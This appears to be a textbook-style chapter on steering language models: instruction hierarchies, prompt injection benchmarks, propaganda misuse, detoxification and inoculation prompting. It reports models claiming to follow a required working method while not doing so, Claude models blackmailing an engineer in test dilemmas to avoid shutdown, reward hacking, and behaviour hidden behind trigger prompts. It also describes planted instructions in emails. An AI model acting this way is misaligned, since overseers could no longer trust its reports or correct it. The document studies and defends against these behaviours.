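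The best model in the main test, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, almost the same as in this example. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount, but their side effects fell much less. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Errors were also larger when requests went against common associations. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions.

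More detailed prompts brought the size of the requested change closer to the target, but large side effects remained. Generating several rewrites and having a program keep the one closest to the target worked better. With four rewrites, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the error by at most 0.031.

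Chang and colleagues also trained the small model with reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone. Its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's lower score was partly an artefact, because the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids side effects but makes none of the changes the user asked for.

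All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The measure also treats every unrequested change as a fault, although many people who ask for harder text would accept text that is also more formal. The internet provider can still use the measure as a check by recording a notice's length and reading level before and after asking for a calmer tone.

### Whose instruction comes first

The constraints so far have all come from one person, but a deployed model receives text from several sources. A broadband provider's developers might write a system prompt that limits a chat assistant to broadband questions, while a customer asks it for investment advice. The assistant may then open an email that contains other instructions.

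An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024, with the system prompt first, the user's message next and the output of tools, such as web pages, last. The model should still follow instructions from a lower source when they are compatible with those from higher ones. If the system prompt specifies short answers and the user asks for French, the model should write a short answer in French.

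OpenAI ranks instructions by source in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. Many of the style rules are defaults that a developer or user can change.

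Anthropic takes a less rigid approach in its constitution, published in January 2026. It asks its model Claude to trust Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on the model) and users in roughly that order, but this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users, but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Like the Model Spec, the constitution treats instructions inside a document as information, not orders.

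Both documents would let the provider limit its assistant to broadband questions. Anthropic's would also have the assistant tell the customer that it can't give investment advice.

### Training a model to respect the order

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-priority instruction either agreed or conflicted with a higher-priority one. When the two agreed, the target response followed both. When they conflicted, the target was the response the model would have given without seeing the lower-priority instruction. Both kinds of example are necessary, because a model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore users altogether.

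Later developers have kept this structure. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages. Other researchers used reinforcement learning on VerIH, a dataset in which system and user constraints sometimes conflict and a program can check the answers.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses simple conflicts between two text-processing tasks to train models. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message asks it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The right response wraps the user's message in tags without carrying it out. Two models trained on such conflicts by direct preference optimisation improved on four hierarchy benchmarks,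 which covered realistic tasks and conflicts absent from the training data. Their scores on tasks without conflicts stayed about the same.

One of those four benchmarks, XIH-Bench, comes from *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). It varies the languages of the competing instructions and also runs each task without the lower-priority instruction. Without that run, a model that can't do the task at all would seem to be disobeying the hierarchy.

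### How well models respect it

Models did poorly in early tests of conflicting instructions. In the 2025 benchmark IHEval (Zhang and colleagues), the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion*, also from 2025, Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of contradictory constraints, one in the system message and one in the user's. According to *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), which cites their results, GPT-4o obeyed the higher-priority constraint 47.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.3%.

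Geng and colleagues tested each pair of conflicting instructions in both directions. If the system message asked for capitals and the user asked for lower case in one prompt, another prompt swapped the two requests. A model that always wrote in lower case, regardless of which message asked for it, would therefore follow the system message half the time. Neither of the two models followed it more often than that.

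Models still vary a great deal in whether they follow the system message or the user when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on contradictory rules about format and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user and some showed no preference between them. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system message.

The same study examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user. A linear measurement of these activations could predict whether the model would follow the system message or the user. Steering along a direction based on this measurement raised how often the model followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The activations therefore carry a signal that affects which instruction the model follows, although this experiment covered only one model and four conflicts.

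*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, is the broadest of these tests. It gave 32 model configurations 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, text from a tool contained an instruction the user had never given. The table shows how often the models kept to the higher-priority requirement.

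| Requirement | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Format and language | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete content | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Keeping information private | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| What it may do with them | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | |
| Keeping to the user's task | | 66.6% |
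| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The differences within a column matter as much as the averages. Models kept well to permitted topics, which is encouraging for the broadband assistant. They were much worse at obeying a complete ban on tools (53.2%) than a ban on one tool (89.5%). A developer who wants no tool use is better off not giving the model any tools.

The result for system prompts seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that when style rules in the system prompt and user messages contradicted each other, coding agents followed each about equally often. The type of conflict may explain the difference, since a user who asks for a forbidden word is plainly breaking a rule, whereas two style preferences may look like equally valid requests.

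The wording of the system prompt also made a large difference. Models directly asked to break a rule kept it 78.3% of the time when the prompt only stated the rule, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. A stricter version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the score fell to 85.0%. To pass this version, models had to both keep the rule and give that refusal, so the lower score doesn't mean that they broke the rule more often.

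### Instructions inside documents

In prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text that a model will read. A customer's email might include a line telling the assistant to approve a larger service credit. The model receives the developer's rules and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, so it has to learn which parts carry authority.

Individual models varied widely around the averages in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in *IH-Benchmark*, and GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2%, while Qwen3 235B resisted only 5.4%. Models that did well on the other kind of conflict did not always resist planted instructions. Grok 4.20 obeyed the system prompt over the user 92.7% of the time but resisted only 61.2% of planted instructions.

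A warning in the system prompt helped some models. The average rose from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with a brief note that tool text is untrusted, and to 76.2% with a detailed warning. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9% but barely changed the result for Qwen3 235B, so a provider can only know whether its warning works by testing it on its own model.

Planted instructions were more likely to change the language or format of a model's answer than to make the model reveal private information, which is a more dangerous failure. The models resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a document contained, and this can also do harm. A false summary of a customer's complaint, for example, could lead the provider to make a wrong decision.

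Even a perfect score has limits, because a model usually passed by not following the planted instruction, whether or not it finished the user's task. McCauley and colleagues also used fixed scenarios with one user message each, so the results don't show how well a model would resist someone who changes the attack after each failure.

### Instructions about how to work

Some instructions concern how a model does a task, and the finished text does not show whether it followed them. An auditor might tell a model to open fifty files one by one, but the model could run a single command over all of them and return a report that looks the same.

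Shin calls the difference between what models say about their method and what they do the compliance gap:

gap = share of sessions in which the model says it follows the method − share in which it does

Shin measured the second share from tool-call logs, which the surrounding software records automatically. If a model agrees to read files one by one in all ten sessions but does so in only three, the gap is 70 percentage points.

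In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and 2025 had fifty files to check and a tool that could process them in one batch. Under the default prompt, no model read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Shin reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

This result is ambiguous because Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files". If the models received nothing more, using the batch tool was sensible and broke no instruction. When told explicitly "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. The safest conclusion is that most models followed a clear instruction about method, but some ignored it.

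Compliance also depended heavily on the task:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this to how developers train models. If the reward depends only on the text, training rewards a model for writing down its reasons, because people can see them, but not for opening files one at a time. The pattern fits this explanation, although the tasks also differ in difficulty and number of steps. The argument would not apply to training in which a program checks both the model's text and its actions.

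Shin also argues, with a proof, that nobody can detect the gap from the text alone. But the proof covers only the part of a model's behaviour that is statistically independent of its text, which by definition nobody can read from the text, and it doesn't establish how large that part is. In the experiment, nine people read only the models' written output, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. LLM judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. The text therefore seems to contain some evidence, but far too little to rely on.

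Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%, and a single correction during the session brought the model back to the right method in all 30 sessions under the default prompt. Models also followed the instruction more often when the prompt repeated it in several places (65% of the time) than when it was in a tool's description (26%).

If the internet provider tells a model to look up each customer's account before writing about a service credit, its software should count the lookups in the log, because the model may write "I have checked your account" without having done so.

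## How controllable text generation is misused

Much like the internet provider, a propagandist needs many pieces of text that make a given point in a given tone for particular readers. A model that nobody could control would be little use for this, because someone would have to search through many drafts to find a usable one. An instruction removes most of that work and lets one person choose the audience, tone, apparent source and claim separately, then change one and run the model again.

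### Invented news in 2019

CTRL, an early controllable language model, was trained on texts that included web pages labelled with their addresses. Keskar and colleagues gave it a made-up CNN address containing a September 2007 date and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm". CTRL wrote a news report in which George W. Bush met Tony Blair at Downing Street to discuss Iraq, with quotations from Blair. No such meeting took place, and Blair had left office that June.

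The web address also controlled the kind of story. CTRL generated a story about astronomy when "star-spotted" appeared in a CNN address, but one about a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder when the same words appeared in the address of an entertainment site. It added a reporter's name and an anonymous source to the second story.

A web address sets an article's outlet, date and subject, but gives only loose control over what the article claims. Grover, another model from 2019, introduced in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, allowed more control. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes in its review of earlier work that Grover could write an article to fit a given headline, which usually states the article's claim.

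### Toxic text on request

Instruction tuning also gave people finer control over harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues had their models continue 5,000 openings, some already toxic, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. They told the models to be respectful, told them to be biased, or gave neither instruction. The table shows average toxicity for models with 175 billion parameters.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 after demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
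|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic when the prompt asked for respect and much more toxic when the prompt asked for bias. Toxicity differed between those two prompts by 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.204 for InstructGPT, so the same change of wording had about four times the effect on InstructGPT.

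The middle column suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of this, because the model trained only on demonstrations was hardly more sensitive to the wording than GPT-3. The effect also varied with model size. When asked to be biased, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512 and the 1.3-billion-parameter version only 0.263.

Training a model to follow instructions does not train it to refuse harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in their training data and let the model produce harmful text if a user asked for it. They warned that a model that follows users' intentions better is also easier to misuse, and noted that the same methods could teach a model to refuse.

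Developers have since trained their models to refuse harmful requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations, and harm may be harder for a model to detect in a request that looks like office work. People also sometimes defeat safeguards altogether.

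### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such text changes minds. They started with six real articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. One falsely claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall.

For each of six topics, researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style and length. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics. As a control, they also said whether they agreed with the main claims of the other four topics without reading about them.

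| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three articles | 52.7% |

With a few examples in the prompt, the model made the intended claim in 16 of 18 articles (89%). A person could find and remove the other two by reading them, and once those were removed, the difference from the original propaganda was not statistically significant. Stating the claim plainly in the prompt and correcting English errors in the example articles helped about as much.

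The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers to pick the best of the three articles, so part of its lead is luck. They did not select the original articles this way. The survey also measured agreement immediately after people read a single article, which they read only because they were taking part in the survey.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

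*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real campaign run through DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and used fictitious journalists. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from partisan sites word for word. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

Some of the operators' instructions are known because the model added notes to its articles and the operators published the notes by mistake. According to one note, the article "adopts a cynical tone" towards the American government and NATO. Another mentioned instructions to favour Republicans and show Democrats in a bad light. These instructions are ordinary soft constraints on tone, and the notes are the kind of extra remark that the internet provider prevents with "Write only the notice".

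After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. They could also draw on more sources, because they no longer needed articles that already had the right slant. They could take a mainstream report and have the model add the slant.

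The switch did not seem to lower the quality of the articles. In a survey of 880 Americans, articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. Wack and colleagues also report that topics became more diverse, but their main measure averages how many topics each article mixes, so a site that covered a hundred subjects in a hundred single-subject articles would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence of diversity.

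### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which an article cannot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

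The experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- **The instruction.** Telling models only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some strategies from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.
- **Choosing among replies.** The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This added 2.32 points for two open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.
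- **Fine-tuning on successful conversations.** This had no significant effect on persuasion.
- **Personal information.** Telling the model about the listener's views or background added only 0.43 points on average.
- **Model size.** Ten times as much computation in pretraining went with a gain of 1.59 points.

An actor with a small model and a good selection method could match a much larger system, at least as of 2025. Personal information had only a small effect, although many people had expected tailored messages to be the main danger.

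The most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when the instruction called for facts and evidence, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.22 points.

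The number of claims seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make information up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The instruction to give facts reliably produced more statements that sounded factual, but they were not always true, and models may have been less accurate because they had to produce many claims.

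*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

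The models' advantage came largely from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it.

Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. An operator who doesn't care about accuracy therefore loses little by ignoring it.

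### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies publish accounts of misuse that they have found and stopped. Several recent cases involve a false identity or a borrowed air of authority:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel.
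- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.
- OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. The people behind them also used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins, to tidy spreadsheets and to polish reports on their own work.
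- In a 2025 case, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* (2025), a commercial service used Claude both to write posts and to make tactical decisions for more than 100 bot accounts.

Fraudsters use the same kinds of control. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes deceptive job offers and a probable scam from Cambodia that offered people paid tasks. A report from Anthropic (2025) describes a bot for romance scams and a service that supplied false identities. A romance scammer has to stay in one affectionate character over many messages, possibly in a language the scammer doesn't speak well, which constrains the persona and tone of the text.

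These details show what operators tried to do, but they are weak evidence of reach, because a hundred bot accounts may have a million readers or mostly follow one another. There is better evidence that DC Weekly had an audience. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But this is little evidence of the reach of AI-written text, since the operators crafted such stories carefully and probably used the rewritten news mainly as background to make the site look real.

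### Capability and observed effect

Experiments probably overstate the effect of AI persuasion in ordinary life. Participants in the 2026 experiments had agreed to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people may want to spend that long discussing politics with a chatbot. Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

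An operator might gain more by getting more people to talk to a model than by making the model more persuasive. As a rough calculation, suppose an operator contacts a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation. If each of those 10,000 people keeps a change of 1.9 points, the average change across the million is 0.019 points. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.038, whereas getting half of the million to have a full conversation would raise it to 0.95.

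The main objection to this view is that the known campaigns are a biased sample, since they may differ from those nobody has caught. DC Weekly revealed its use of GPT-3 by publishing notes that a more careful operator would have deleted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so one company may see only part of a campaign. If operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer cannot see how they use it.

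Companies also choose which cases to publish. In 2025, Anthropic described its examples as "representative of broader patterns" (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models*, 2025). Its September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, and Anthropic said the cases "aren't typical misuse" but some of the most notable (CyberScoop, 2026). Readers can't calculate how common or effective misuse is from either selection.

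The bias could be large. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, of which 10 reach a wide audience. If investigators catch half of the unsuccessful campaigns but only one in ten of the successful ones, they will find 45 failures and one success. Successful campaigns will appear to make up about 2% of the total instead of 10%.

But successful campaigns could also be overrepresented among the known cases, because journalists and platforms may more easily notice a campaign with a large audience. If investigators caught eight of the ten successful campaigns and only a fifth of the others, successes would make up 31% of the known cases. The reply is therefore a good reason not to treat the known campaigns as proof that AI propaganda has little effect, but it is not evidence of a large hidden effect.

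Better evidence would have to come from the social media platforms. They could investigate a random sample of accounts, whether or not those accounts had raised suspicion, and record how many real people saw each account's posts. This would still miss private messages, where much fraud takes place. Audience size would also be a poor measure of the harm from fraud, because a scammer can profit from a single victim.

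## Deploying a steerable model safely

Suppose the internet provider wants a chat assistant that any customer can use. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on several years of chats between its staff and customers, a few of which contain rude replies. The provider has to decide what the model should learn from these chats, what customers may change, how to test the assistant, who gets access and what to monitor after launch.

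### What removing toxicity costs

The provider could delete the rude chats, or steer the model away from rude words during decoding. Both need a toxicity classifier, and two studies in 2021 found that such methods do the most damage to text by and about minority groups.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification raised models' perplexity disproportionately on African-American English and on text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of prompts in African-American English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), detoxification improved models' scores on automatic measures of toxicity but made the models less able to write about marginalised groups, even positively.

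A classifier learns what toxic text looks like from data in which the word "gay" appears in many insults, so it learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. For example, if the toxic helper model in DExperts gives "gay" three times the probability that the non-toxic one does, and the strength α is 2, DExperts divides the word's probability by nine before rescaling. Unless the helpers have learned enough about context, this happens in friendly sentences as well as in insults.

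Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, and a current model instructed to be polite may avoid much of this damage. The correlation still matters wherever a developer uses a toxicity classifier to choose training data or block replies. If the provider deletes chats this way, it should check whether it deletes chats in some dialects more often than others. Labelling the rude replies instead, as in pretraining on quality labels, would keep the text but depend on the same classifier.

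### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups published a method that needs no classifier, called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, leave the bad examples in the training data and add an instruction that asks for them:

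1. Take training examples that mix a wanted behaviour with an unwanted one, such as correct answers about broadband in a rude tone.
2. Add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", and leave the responses as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples.
4. Leave the request out when the model goes into use.

The model learns to be rude when asked, rather than by default. Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the request makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish response a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss only 0.1. Because training changes a model to lower its loss, it would then change little about the language the model uses.

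They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included a request for Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When they included a request for capitals instead, the model kept answering in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation was imperfect, because the request for Spanish also made the model less likely to use capitals.

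Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced those answers on three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice in general rather than insecure code. A prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the fault had no such effect.

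Wichers and colleagues ran the closest test to the provider's problem. They trained a small Qwen model on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Their baseline used ordinary training and added a safety instruction only at test time. Four of five inoculation prompts produced less harassment than this baseline and slightly raised persuasiveness. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work.

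One recommended way to choose a prompt is to try several on the model before training and keep the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between how much bad behaviour a prompt brought out and its later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check fails if the model doesn't follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models often ignored requests for harmful behaviour, perhaps because they had learned to refuse them. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

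The provider could add its request to every chat without first finding the rude ones, since Wichers and colleagues saw no significant loss of performance when they inoculated clean data. However, inoculation lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints, after training on Reddit replies. So the provider would have to retest whether the model keeps to word limits and includes required phrases.

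### Later evidence on inoculation

The 2025 papers covered only fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and an inoculation prompt, which asks for cheating, may make it cheat more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two Qwen models cheated on nearly every task while the prompt was present and almost never after it was removed.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on unrelated evaluations. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation, models still cheated but scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. They also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable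 benefit from inoculation, so whether it works may depend on the model or the set-up.

They then tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when asked, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models without inoculation. A model's stated opinion was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn in later training.

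The most serious limit is that inoculation can hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in the training format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in nine of them the behaviour almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. With the training instruction restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some models, the behaviour also returned with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal, since a different one caused much less trouble.

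Inoculation may also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the bad behaviour. The provider could reduce this risk by adding examples in which the assistant politely declines requests to be rude.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

A developer can't write a training example for every situation, so good behaviour has to carry over beyond the examples. Anthropic studied this after finding that Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

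Adding an instruction about honesty and ethics when generating the transcripts, then removing it before training, gave a better result. The responses then included the assistant's reasons for acting as it did, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. This works like inoculation in reverse. Because the training prompt contains no request for good behaviour, the model learns to behave well by default.

Training on situations unlike the test worked even better. In one dataset, the users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents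 about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw this when training on near-copies of their test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. They and Lindsey can both be right, because they report which methods worked best on a few measures, while Lindsey describes how such training often turns out.

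Further experiments, some also by Anthropic researchers, suggest when training on documents helps. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values because they had trained on different documents beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that later training can easily undo this effect. Their model learned from 190 million tokens of documents to follow a charter when choosing ships for a trade route, and it did so 90% of the time. When 164 of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

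Their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, but the result is a warning to the provider. If its staff sometimes broke its rules in the old chats, a few chats where they did so could outweigh a long document about good service.

### What customers may change

A system prompt is the easiest way to set the assistant's rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow them. The prompt is part of the condition c in p(y | c), so it can make a forbidden reply very improbable but not impossible. Each message from the customer also changes c, and the models in *IH-Benchmark* sometimes gave users what the system prompt prohibited. Training doesn't guarantee compliance either, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

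Ordinary software should prevent anything that must never happen. For example, the system prompt can tell the assistant to offer a credit of no more than £2, but the billing system should also reject anything larger. The assistant can't reveal another customer's address if the software never gives it access to that address.

Customers can safely choose the language, length and perhaps formality of replies. The provider should offer these as a short menu of settings, each with a fixed instruction that it has tested. Letting customers write their own standing instructions would be more flexible, but nobody can test every instruction in advance, and the results of Dubiński and colleagues show that even a harmless one can bring back behaviour from training.

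### What to test before release

The same study shows why an ordinary set of test questions isn't enough. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to someone who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person felt bored on a fishing trip. If most of its rude chats were arguments about bills, the provider should test many such arguments. It should also run every test with the real system prompt, with each menu setting, and with the inoculation prompt if it used one.

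The provider should set aside some tests that it never uses to improve the model. Otherwise, the model's scores may improve much more than its behaviour, as happened with the near-copies in *Teaching Claude Why*. Fixes for a well-defined fault can still work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations.

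A model that passes every test may also still produce violations in use. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a violation, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 violations per million requests. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble customers' actual requests.

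### Who gets access

In 2019, developers disagreed about how to release a model that could write convincing text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse such as fake news and spam. It released the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February and the full version (1.5 billion) in November. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse and ways to detect the model's text.

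Keskar and colleagues released the full 1.63-billion-parameter CTRL model at once in September. Experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed the plan beforehand, and the team worked through scenarios of malicious use. They published a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. They argued that voluntary moratoriums had historically been inadequate for technologies with many uses.

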